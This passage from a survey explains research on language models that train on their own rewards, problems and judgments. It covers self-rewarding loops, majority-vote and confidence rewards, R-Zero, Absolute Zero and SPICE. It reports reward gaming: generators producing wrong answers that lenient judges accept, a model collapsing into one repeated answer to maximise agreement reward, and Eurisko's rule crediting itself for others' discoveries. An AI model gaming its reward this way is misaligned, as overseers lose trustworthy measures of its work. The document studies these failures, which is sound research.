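| Agreement with human rankings of two answers | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, relative to round 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Mark out of 10 for mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |

The win rate doubled over the two self-rewarded rounds. The model also became a slightly better judge without any new examples of judging, perhaps because judging also involves following instructions. But most of its skill as a judge came from people. Without the judging examples, the fine-tuned model agreed with human rankings 65.1 per cent of the time. The examples raised this by 13.6 points, and the two self-rewarded rounds added another 3.

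Longer answers may explain part of the rise in the win rate, since judges tend to rate them more highly and this model's answers more than doubled in length. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the later versions. That is useful support, but the sample was small and the researchers were not independent judges.

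The model improved little at mathematics and reasoning, and its GSM8K score fell from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent over the two self-rewarded rounds. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to extend the method to mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of its reasoning.

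The wording of the rubric also mattered a great deal. Before any training in judging, the model agreed with human rankings 65.1 per cent of the time with this rubric, but only 26.6 per cent of the time with another five-point scale. Although the model supplied its own rewards during training, the researchers also had Claude 2, a model from another company, compare successive versions to help decide when to stop and which version to keep.

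### Judging the judgments

Yuan and colleagues' loop trains the model to write better answers but doesn't directly train it to judge them better. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a *meta-judge*, which is the same model in a third role. For each request, the model writes seven answers and judges each one 11 times. A program picks the answer whose scores vary most, and the meta-judge compares that answer's judgments in pairs and decides which one in each pair follows the rubric more accurately. Training then favours the best judgment over the worst, as it does with answers.

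The researchers used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and measured its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for answer length. The win rate started at 22.9 per cent. Training on examples based on human rankings raised it to 25.5 per cent before the loop began, and four rounds of the loop raised it to 39.4 per cent. Without the meta-judge, it reached 35.5 per cent after four rounds, so the meta-judge accounts for about 4 of the 16.5 points gained. On a harder set of requests, the model scored 29.1 per cent with the meta-judge and 27.3 per cent without it, a difference within the margin of error.

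The meta-judge soon became less useful. Given two judgments with different scores, it initially preferred the one with the higher score 63 per cent of the time, but after one round of training it did so 98 per cent of the time. As a result, the judge learned to give higher scores. Its average rose over two rounds from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The researchers stopped training the judge after the first two rounds and trained only the generator in the last two.

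Adding a meta-judge doesn't settle where the standard comes from. The meta-judge also needs correction, and in this design nothing outside the model corrected it.

### Agreement as the reward

A model can also reward itself without writing any verdicts. The most common of many independent answers is right more often than a single answer, so it can stand in for an answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, bases its reward on this. The model writes 64 answers to a problem. A program extracts the final result from each, finds the most common result, and gives a reward of 1 to answers that match it and 0 to the rest. Training on 32 of the answers makes the matching ones more probable. People supply the problems and the program, but no correct answers.

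Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, raised its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. It had trained on the exam questions, without the answers, so this is not comparable to an ordinary exam result. However, a model trained on one set of problems also improved on others. On one set of competition problems, a smaller model's answers after training were on average more than 20 points more accurate than its majority vote before training. A model can surpass its original majority vote because the votes become more accurate as it improves.

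The method seems to work even when the vote is usually wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the most common answer was right for only 37 per cent of the problems, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 12 and the model writes ten answers. Two are 8, one is 12, and the other seven are wrong and all different. The vote picks 8, but those seven still get a reward of 0, as they should, so seven of the ten rewards are correct.

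Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain why the method tolerates bad votes. The explanation is only partly reassuring, because the three incorrect rewards still push the model toward the wrong answer. Both answers of 8 earn 1, and the correct answer, 12, earns 0. Since the average reward is 0.2, training makes 8 more probable and 12 less probable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this can continue over several rounds, as a popular wrong answer earns the reward and gains a larger share of the vote each time.

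More votes help only if the model already favours the right answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote: the model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour a less probable one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. A majority vote over 5 answers is right about 68 per cent of the time, and a vote over 65 answers about 95 per cent. If the model gives the right answer only 40 per cent of the time, the vote's accuracy falls from about 32 per cent with 5 answers to about 5 per cent with 65.

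Other researchers have tried to rely less on the vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that keeping only the winner from dozens of answers discards information about the rest, which may include the right one. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) treats the most common answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and also labels some answers as wrong to narrow the search.

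The gains were largest on easy problems. When Zuo and colleagues split the MATH-500 benchmark into five difficulty levels, a model with 1.5 billion weights gained 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest. They suggest that the model knew too little about the hardest problems to learn from its own votes.

Knowledge alone can't explain the results, because the untrained model did worse on the easiest problems (25.9 per cent) than on those of medium difficulty (36.3 per cent). Its answers to the easiest problems also became 73 per cent shorter during training. The model had probably been rambling or failing to state its answers clearly, and part of its gain may have come from learning to finish its answers.

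### Confidence as the reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a model's confidence as its only reward, a method they call Intuitor. They measured confidence by *self-certainty*:

self-certainty = −(1 / nV) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the size of the model's vocabulary, and pᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives token j at position i. The measure is 0 if every token is equally likely at every position, and it grows as the model concentrates probability on fewer tokens.

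For example, suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, its self-certainty at that position is about 0.43. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 2.08. The formula does not depend on whether the favoured token is right.

Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on 7,500 mathematics problems. The model wrote seven answers to each problem, and training made answers with above-average self-certainty more probable and the others less probable. They compared self-certainty with two other rewards on the same problems, one based on the correct answers and one on a vote like that of Zuo and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests and two programming tests, LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval.

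| Reward used in training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Match with the correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Match with the most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Models rewarded for self-certainty did slightly worse on mathematics than models rewarded for correct answers, but better on programming, which was not part of the training. Zhao and colleagues attribute the benefit beyond mathematics to rewarding the whole chain of reasoning rather than just its result.

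A smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, originally got 0.2 per cent of the GSM8K problems right and produced repetitive text. After training on its own confidence, it got 71.1 per cent right. That reward contains no mathematical information, so the model must have already known most of the mathematics and learned to write answers that used it. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies the theory of a similar loop in which the reward is the log-probability of the whole answer.

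### Marking its own integrals

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (also known as RLSR), Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) had a model mark its own work as correct or incorrect, without reference solutions. They chose mathematics problems that are much harder to solve than to check. Finding an integral can take ingenuity, but checking one only requires differentiating it. For example, it may not be obvious that the integral of x cos x is x sin x + cos x. Differentiating that answer gives sin x + x cos x − sin x, which simplifies to x cos x.

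The researchers first tested the idea on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must reach a target using arithmetic on given numbers (for example, 7 × 3 − 2 = 19). They tried four sets of instructions for the judge. With the three looser sets, the generator eventually learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. With the most explicit set, the model improved by about 20 per cent, the same as when a program marked the answers. The researchers had refined those instructions so that the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, which they could identify with a program. That outside check helped them evaluate the judge, although it supplied none of the rewards.

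For integrals, the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights on practice problems that the model itself had generated as variants of problems from the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. The original version of the model was the judge throughout, and it was given only the final answers so that the generator's commentary could not affect its verdicts. The trained model scored 43 per cent on the exam, which the researchers report as an 8 per cent improvement, and GPT-4o scored 42 per cent. The two models were effectively level, since one percentage point on a 20-problem exam is a fifth of a problem.

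On simpler integrals, the generator improved even though the judge rejected about 10 per cent of right answers and accepted about 10 per cent of wrong ones. With those error rates, the odds that an answer is right rise ninefold if the judge accepts it. But the judge accepted more wrong answers as training went on. On the competition problems, the gains eventually stopped, and Simonds and colleagues suspect that the fixed judge was limiting further improvement.

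They also found that a judge can help train a model that solves problems better than the judge does. Training on GPT-4o's verdicts raised another model's score on the integrals from 50 to 67 per cent. This fits the idea that checking an integral is easier than finding one, but the rewards came from a separate model, not from self-evaluation.

### When agreement no longer indicates correctness

Yang and colleagues define self-improvement as a repeated process in which each round builds on the last, so a gain after two rounds is only a start. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested how long majority-vote training keeps working. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on several sets of problems and tested it on exams not used in training. In parallel runs, they used the correct answers instead of the vote.

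At first, training on votes improved the model almost as much as training on correct answers. On two of the three training sets, the two models' best results were also about equal. On the third, DAPO, which contains 17,398 competition problems, the vote-trained model improved for about 400 to 600 training steps and reached about three quarters of the performance that the other model eventually achieved. Then its accuracy collapsed, while the other model kept improving slowly.

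As accuracy fell, the reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This raised the reward because the reward depended on how often the model's answers agreed. If a model solves a hard problem and 60 per cent of its answers agree, its average reward is 0.6, whereas answering "1" to every question earns an average reward of 1 because all the answers agree.

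Samuel's checkers program avoided the same weakness because he kept the value of having more pieces constant. In majority-vote training, agreement is at first a useful sign of correctness, because right answers tend to coincide more often than wrong ones. But the training rewards only agreement, so agreement can eventually stop indicating correctness.

Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training before the collapse, and suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. This keeps most of the benefit and needs far fewer labels than ordinary training, but it again relies on an outside check. They also found that the model's outputs suddenly diverged from the original model's as the collapse began. A developer could watch for this without known answers, though divergence alone doesn't show whether a model has got worse.

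The collapse also casts doubt on Zuo and colleagues' claim that their method allows "unbounded lifelong learning". Their results show a substantial improvement over a limited training period, and the same kind of reward later failed on a larger set of problems.

### Gains from random rewards

Even when accuracy rises, a model's verdicts may not be the cause. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained models with rewards assigned at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Qwen's gains from random rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

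Random rewards favour right and wrong answers equally often, so their effects should cancel out on average. The review describes three competing explanations for how they could still help.

Shao and colleagues proposed that the training algorithm was responsible. To keep training stable, the algorithm *clips* its updates, which limits how far a token's probability can move in one step. Clipping may strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of program code, which seems to help it with mathematics.

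Another possibility is that Qwen had already seen the test. When researchers gave it the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Training might therefore have helped Qwen recall the problems rather than solve them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's developers acknowledged possible contamination, because problems in the MATH training and validation sets closely resemble each other.

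A third group argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, and that random rewards can also help strong models from other families. The experiments used different prompts, models and settings, so the dispute is unresolved.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a related explanation, in which the prompt itself can bring out useful behaviour that random updates sometimes reinforce. The researchers trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the strings. They found the same pattern with Qwen and Llama models. They propose using random rewards to measure how well a model can perform without being told which answers are right.

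These results make some of the gains from self-reward harder to interpret. Zuo and colleagues reported that voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 36.7 points. Random rewards raised that score by 21.4 points. A large gain on this model therefore doesn't prove that its votes were informative, though the two experiments differed too much for the 15.3-point gap to measure what voting contributed.

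The results on other models are better evidence. Voting raised the MATH-500 score of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 from 48.6 to 63.7 per cent, while random rewards did little to improve Llama models, so voting probably supplies useful information. To find out how much, researchers would have to train the same model with random rewards under the same conditions and test it on problems published after the model's release.

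### Combining the model's judgment with outside checks

Some later designs keep the model's judgment but use outside evidence to correct it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds a tool that checks answers before the vote decides the reward, so a well-supported answer can beat a popular wrong one. The method works only on problems a tool can check, but it directly addresses the main weakness of voting.

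Like the Meta-Rewarding model, the proof-writing system DeepSeekMath-V2 had a second level of judging, but its developers trained both levels on mathematicians' marks before relying on them. The Meta-Rewarding model had also learned to judge from human rankings, but its meta-judge had no human examples of good and bad judgments, and one round of training distorted it.

Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, applied a similar idea to open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer. The model compared pairs of its own answers using written rubrics, and these comparisons determined its rewards. Its developers first used existing preference data to train it as a judge. During reinforcement learning, they kept updating the judge with results from tasks with verifiable rewards, such as mathematics, expecting this to make its judgments of other work more reliable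 too. That is plausible for qualities that matter in both kinds of task, such as sound reasoning, but results from mathematics provide little information about whether a story is moving.

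## Can a system set its own problems as well as mark them?

Several language models have improved by solving problems they wrote themselves. These gains have lasted best when something other than the model supplied the answers. Most of the loops described so far began with problems from people, and even in AlphaGo Zero's self-play, the rules of Go set the goal. A system that also chooses what to work on needs some way to tell good problems from bad ones, and researchers faced this difficulty long before language models existed.

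### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's program AM, the subject of his 1976 doctoral thesis, invented mathematical concepts and rated how interesting they were. It began with about 115 simple concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb that Lenat had written. It kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of one concept or generalising another, and always took the task with the highest rating. It was given no theorems to prove and could not have proved them.

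Every concept had a number for its worth, and the rules attached reasons to each task, each with a number for its strength. A task's rating rose with the strength of its reasons and the worth of the concept it concerned. The worths changed as AM worked. For example, a concept's worth rose if AM reached it by two different routes. Lenat could also tell the program that a concept interested him.

AM got from sets to whole numbers, and from there to addition, multiplication and divisors. One of its rules was to look at extreme cases, so AM looked for numbers with very few divisors. Those with exactly two are the prime numbers. It then conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians already knew both statements, but Lenat had not put them into the program.

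AM then stopped producing good ideas. It could invent concepts but not new rules for judging them, and Lenat thought it stalled because the rules he had written suited sets and simple operations but worked poorly for the more advanced concepts it had reached.

Lenat designed Eurisko, his program of the early 1980s, to remove this limit. It treated its rules as concepts too, so it could create, change and rate them. A rule gained worth when it helped to produce a valuable discovery. One of the program's own rules soon reached almost the maximum worth, and Lenat could not at first see what it had contributed. He then found that it searched for valuable discoveries by other rules and added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the rules could alter nearly all of Eurisko's code, they could have altered any safeguard as well. Lenat finally barred the rules from changing a small part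 of the program, much as Samuel had fixed the value of extra pieces in checkers.

Eurisko did better on tasks where test results could correct its ratings. It designed fleets for the science-fiction wargame Traveller and tested them in simulated battles. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat weeded out bad ideas along the way, and he estimated that he deserved about 60 per cent of the credit.

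Lenat and John Seely Brown reconsidered both programs in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts partly by altering these programs. In Lisp, a natural test for whether two lists are equal compares their first items and then applies the same test to the rest. Deleting the comparison of first items turns this into a test for whether the lists have the same length, the idea behind counting, because the program then checks only whether they run out together.

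Lisp is built from lists and functions, so a small change to a Lisp program for one mathematical concept often gives another sensible concept. Lenat and Brown concluded that much of AM's success came from this close fit between Lisp and mathematics. The same kind of change mostly produced nonsense when applied to Eurisko's rules, which were longer programs. Lenat had therefore unintentionally supplied part of AM's standard of "good" by choosing Lisp.

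### What makes a self-made problem useful

Language models can write plausible problems without a carefully chosen notation, but problems worth training on are hard to write. Such a problem must have a solution and some way to check an answer, and it must be neither trivial nor hopeless for the model that will attempt it.

The last requirement follows from comparing each score with the group's average, as in the example with four proofs. If a model succeeds at all eight attempts at a problem, or fails at all eight, every score equals the average, so training on that problem doesn't change the model.

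Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, turned this into a reward for the *proposer*, the role in which a model writes problems. The *solver*, which is the same model in another role, attempts each problem several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

The reward for a problem is 0 if the solver always or never gets it right, 0.5 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.875 if it succeeds once in eight attempts. The formula therefore gives the highest rewards for problems the solver almost never solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

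### Absolute Zero: a program interpreter supplies the answers

In Absolute Zero, the model writes a short program and an input for it. A Python interpreter then runs the program and records the output. For example, if the program squares a number and adds 1, an input of 3 gives an output of 10.

Each such triplet can become one of three kinds of problem. In the first, the solver predicts the output from the program and the input. In the second, it finds an input that produces the output, and −3 is as good an answer as 3 because the interpreter checks only that the result is 10. In the third, it writes the program from a description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and the interpreter tests that program on the other half. The interpreter discards programs that crash or give different results on two runs, and a filter removes those that use certain risky packages.

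The researchers supplied a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training from this example raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model on standard programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although this training used only programming tasks.

The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected, averaged 48.6. That model started from the general version of Qwen2.5, which Absolute Zero raised only to 46.8, so human problems still did slightly better from the same starting point. It is impressive that Absolute Zero came so close without any.

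Larger models gained more. The code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off, but the other two were still improving after 200 training steps, so the experiment did not show where their gains would end.

Training the proposer accounted for a small part of the gain. When Zhao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight general model only as a solver, it reached 45.4, a gain of 5.6 points compared with 7 for the full method. The proposer normally sees earlier tasks and a request to write something different. Removing those tasks lowered the score more, to 43.8. The researchers suggest that the examples keep the problems varied.

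### R-Zero: the solver votes on the answers

Absolute Zero is limited to problems whose answers a program can check. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the interpreter with a majority vote among the solver's own answers. It started with two copies of one model and trained one to propose problems and the other to solve them.

In each round, the researchers train the proposer while the solver stays fixed. The proposer then writes 8,000 mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. A question enters the training set if between three and seven of the answers match the most common one, which becomes the official answer. Finally the solver trains on those questions. The proposer's reward is

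r = 1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

where p is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. The reward is 1 when half of them match and 0 when they all do. A penalty for questions that share too much wording with others in the same batch reduces it.

The table shows the average mathematics score of three Qwen3 models.

| Weights | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
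| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Every model made most of its gains in the first round. The larger ones began to decline later, but all three were below their peak by the fourth round. In a separate comparison, the largest of these models gained 7.4 points with a trained proposer and 2.4 with an untrained one, so training the proposer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero.

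In such a loop, a solver's reward can fall simply because the questions have become harder. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, shows the reward dropping sharply each time new, harder questions arrive. The benchmarks in the table have fixed questions and independent answers, so a lower score there means the solver has become worse.

In R-Zero's first round, about 79 per cent of the answers the solver chose by vote were correct. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin et al., 2025) reports that the figure later fell to 63 per cent. The proposer was learning to write questions that divided the solver, and a divided vote is less likely to be right. Chengsong Huang, R-Zero's lead author, told VentureBeat that such a system is "no longer limited by the scope of human knowledge or data", but the fall in accuracy suggests that it is limited by the quality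 of its own answers.

### Why the questions went wrong

Disagreement among answers can also mean the question is bad. Suppose the proposer asks for the area of a triangle with sides of 5 and 6, and gives no third side or angle. Five of the solver's ten attempts assume a right angle and answer 15, while the other five make different guesses. Half the answers agree, so this unanswerable question earns the full reward before any penalty for repetition. It also passes the filter, and training then teaches the solver that the answer is 15. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) similarly criticizes R-Zero's reward for measuring how confused the solver is rather than whether the solver would improve by solving the problem.

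In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that this happens on a large scale. They ran R-Zero on the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model and had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, assess a sample of 200 questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth. Huang and colleagues had expected their filter to remove ambiguous questions. In the fifth round it did the reverse, and only 27.6 per cent of the questions that passed were valid.

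Li and colleagues tested whether bad questions do harm by making two training sets of 1,273 questions each. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. One also contained 507 invalid questions, and the other contained repaired versions of those 507. The untrained model scored 46.2. It scored 46.5 after training on the set with invalid questions and 49.9 after training on the set with repaired ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did the repairs, so some of the benefit may have come from a stronger model's skill at writing questions.

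The questions also became repetitive. Three types of question made up 59.5 per cent of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero's repetition penalty missed most of this because it compares wording. The proposer could change the names and numbers in a question without changing the mathematics, and the penalty's grouping method split the most common type into 22 groups.

Li and colleagues then continued R-Zero for ten rounds. Its score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 34.6 in the tenth, well below where the model had started. By then, only about 2 per cent of its majority answers to valid questions were correct. The peak was a gain of 2.9 points, compared with the 6.5 that Huang and colleagues had reported. The gain was smaller mainly because Li and colleagues measured a higher score for the untrained model.

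### SPICE: problems drawn from documents

One remedy is to give the proposer information that the solver lacks. In SPICE, one model again plays both roles. The proposer is given a passage from one of 20,000 web documents and writes a question and an answer based on it, while the solver is given only the question. A proposer that relies on its own knowledge can write few questions that the solver can't already answer, and Liu and colleagues argue that this is one reason such loops stall.

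In one example of how the questions change, the same passage about the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon appeared at two points in training. At step 50, the proposer asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. At step 480, it described an alien planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse, gave the sizes of the moon and star and the distance to the moon, and asked for the distance to the star. The solver has to set up a proportion to answer this second question.

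Liu and colleagues measured this change by holding each role fixed in turn. The proposer's questions became harder, as a solver saved at step 200 answered 55 per cent of the questions from the proposer at that step but only 35 per cent of those from the proposer at step 640. The solver also improved over the same period, with its success rate on questions from the step-200 proposer rising from 55 to 85 per cent.

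The 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model's average score on eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 35.8 to 44.9. Three other models gained between 5.7 and 11.9 points. Liu and colleagues also ran the rival methods on the same Qwen3 model, where R-Zero averaged 39.5 and Absolute Zero 40.7.

The documents account for only part of the improvement. In a comparison of training runs, the model reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them, so about 60 per cent of the gain didn't depend on them. The people who choose the documents also influence what the model learns. Mathematical documents alone gave the best mathematics scores, and general documents alone gave the best scores on general reasoning.

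SPICE's proposer gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds half the time. With eight attempts per question, the reward is 1 if the solver is right four times, about 0.37 if it is right once, and about 0.04 if it is always or never right. Liu and colleagues compared this reward with others in the same system, and it gave the best results, averaging 50.6 in mathematics and 35.0 in general reasoning. R-Zero's reward averaged 50.0 and 33.9, and Absolute Zero's, which favors very hard problems, averaged 48.2 and 30.8.

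SPICE improved steadily until training ended after 640 steps, so the experiment doesn't show when the gains would have stopped. The system accepts any question in the right format, without a separate check that the proposer's answer follows from the passage. Having the passage makes the proposer less likely to invent facts, but it can still misread the text. *Dr. Zero* (2026) extends self-made problems to models that answer questions by searching for information, and reports that these models match or exceed strong systems trained on supervised data.

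### R-Quest: teaching the solver to reject bad questions

Li and colleagues tried to keep R-Zero's design but fix its questions. Their method, R-Quest, first trains the solver to answer valid questions and reply "invalid" to the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the labels and answers for this stage. The rest of the training uses no stronger model.

In each round, the solver makes nine attempts at every new question. If it rejects the question in more than half of them, the proposer receives a negative reward. A frozen copy of the original model also compares each question with eight others from the same batch and decides whether any of them is a variation of the same task. A single match removes the proposer's reward for difficulty. If 10 per cent of the other questions are of the same type, a new one passes this test about 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸). If 30 per cent are, it passes about 6 per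 cent of the time.

R-Quest scored higher than R-Zero's best result in all ten rounds and finished at 51.9, its highest score. From the fourth round on, at least 94.5 per cent of its questions were valid. Removing the validity test made performance collapse in the later rounds, while removing the comparison between questions caused a milder decline that left scores above the untrained model's. Emphasising novelty more, by comparing each question with 16 others instead of eight, made the questions more varied but lowered scores, possibly because it discouraged harder versions of familiar problems.

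This is the best evidence so far that such a loop can run for ten rounds without collapsing, but it is weaker evidence that a loop can keep improving. R-Quest had already reached 51.6 within the first five rounds, so the next five added only 0.3 points to its best score. The ten-round test also used a single, fairly small model.

The solver also remained an imperfect judge. By the tenth round it rejected 86 per cent of invalid questions in a held-out set, but its overall accuracy implies that it also rejected about 40 per cent of valid ones. That is tolerable in a filter, since the proposer can always write more questions. The solver's wrong answers are a more serious problem, as only about 55 per cent of its majority answers to valid questions were correct in that round. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the original labels and also made these assessments, so the validity figures, unlike the benchmark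 scores, partly measure how well the solver learned that model's opinion.

### Inventing problems and marking them

These experiments suggest that letting models set their own problems has worked better than letting them mark their own answers. In Absolute Zero, the model wrote nearly every task and Python supplied the answers, and the larger models were still improving late in training. In R-Zero, the model both set the problems and marked the answers, and it lost its gains within a few rounds. The two systems differ in other ways, including the kind of problem, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the marking.

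In SPICE, the 4-billion-weight solver scored 44.9 when it wrote questions for itself from documents, and 43.0 when a fixed model with 32 billion weights wrote the questions. The much larger problem-setter was no better than the small model's own changing questions. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) goes further in treating problem-setting as the easier job, and doesn't train the proposer at all. But it still takes the official answers from the solver's own responses, which is the weaker part of R-Zero.

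R-Zero's proposer had no trouble producing questions, but most of the later ones were invalid, and R-Zero had no reliable way to reject them. Deciding whether a question makes sense is a judgment, so the invalid questions point to poor judgment rather than an inability to invent problems. In Absolute Zero, the interpreter discarded programs that did not run. In R-Quest, the solver rejected bad questions after learning from a stronger model. Like R-Zero, AM could go on producing new material, but its ratings stopped picking out the good concepts.

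AM was designed to rate whether a concept was interesting, which the modern systems are not designed to do. The proposers in Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SPICE are rewarded for problems that are difficult for one particular solver, and a problem can have the right difficulty without being worth solving. Chen and colleagues distinguish checking a result from the earlier step of choosing what is worth evaluating, and they argue that better checkers don't solve the second problem. People chose what these models would practise (programming, mathematics and general reasoning) and wrote the tests used to measure the results.

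## Can a loop improve with no information from outside?

A closed loop receives no data, labels or test results from outside the model. It can improve a model's answers for a while, because a model often holds information that it doesn't use well. But it can't teach the model a fact that nothing in its weights implies, and over many rounds the model tends to lose some of what it knew. Few of the loops described so far were closed, though R-Zero came close, since its only answer key was its solver's majority vote.

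### The data processing inequality

The case against closed loops rests on a theorem about *mutual information*. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X; Y), measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose X is the result of a fair coin toss, and a witness reports it correctly 90 per cent of the time. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss, compared with 1 bit from a witness who is always right. If a second person hears only the report and passes it on, also with 90 per cent accuracy, the retold version is right 82 per cent of the time and carries about 0.32 bits. According to the *data processing inequality*, nothing the second person does with the report can produce more than 0.53 bits of information about the toss, unless they have another source of information about it.

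Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to models that train on their own output. Let X be whatever makes an answer to the task correct, and let Zₜ be the state of the model after round t. The model uses Zₜ to write training data Dₜ, and training on Dₜ produces the next state. Each link in this chain depends only on the one before it:

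X → Zₜ → Dₜ → Zₜ₊₁

The model is in the position of the second person, so

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

At best, the model keeps all the information it had about the task. Li and colleagues expect it to lose some in practice, because each round uses a finite sample of outputs and training is imperfect. Sampling more varied answers doesn't help by itself, since random numbers carry no information about the task.

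This version of the argument assumes that the next model learns only from the generated data, but training usually starts from the current weights. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by letting the new weights depend on both the current weights and the generated data. It reaches the same limit, because data that a model generates from its weights can't add any information about X to what those weights already contain. The limit applies to every method of generating data and training on it, as long as neither step uses any signal about X besides the current weights.

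An outside signal, S, loosens the limit. Li and colleagues show that

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The last term is the information about the task that S adds to what is already in the model. An answer key adds a lot on problems the model gets wrong and almost nothing on problems it reliably gets right.

Li and colleagues count a frozen judge as an outside signal because it doesn't change with the model. That makes sense if the judge learned its standard from people. But some loops use a frozen copy of the model itself, as R-Quest does to compare questions. That copy contains only what the model had at the start. It can stop the model from drifting or restore something the model has lost, but by the same inequality it can't raise the model's information above the starting level.

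### A judge with no fixed standard

Li and colleagues describe such a closed loop from their unfinished work on following instructions. They trained a model to judge whether replies met a user's requirements, such as being concise or using a certain format. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, with no correct list to check them against, and each round of training used its own earlier verdicts. Its criticisms in any single round looked reasonable, but it accepted fewer replies each round until it rejected nearly all of them. The replies were the same throughout, so only the judge's criteria had changed.

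They give no figures for this experiment. The inequality implies only that the judge can't gain information, not that it will become stricter. The Meta-Rewarding model's judge drifted the other way, towards higher scores. Nothing in a closed loop could distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the quality of the work.

An inconsistent judge may do much less harm than a drifting one. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had a judge mark 1,000 replies 16 times each against lists of requirements. For only 24 per cent of the replies did it give the same verdicts every time. Yet a model trained on this judge's rewards improved, and the improvement carried over well to new kinds of request. Random errors push training in different directions and largely cancel out, while a drifting standard keeps pushing it the same way. This judge was also given its requirements and didn't have to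 infer them.

### What more thinking can add

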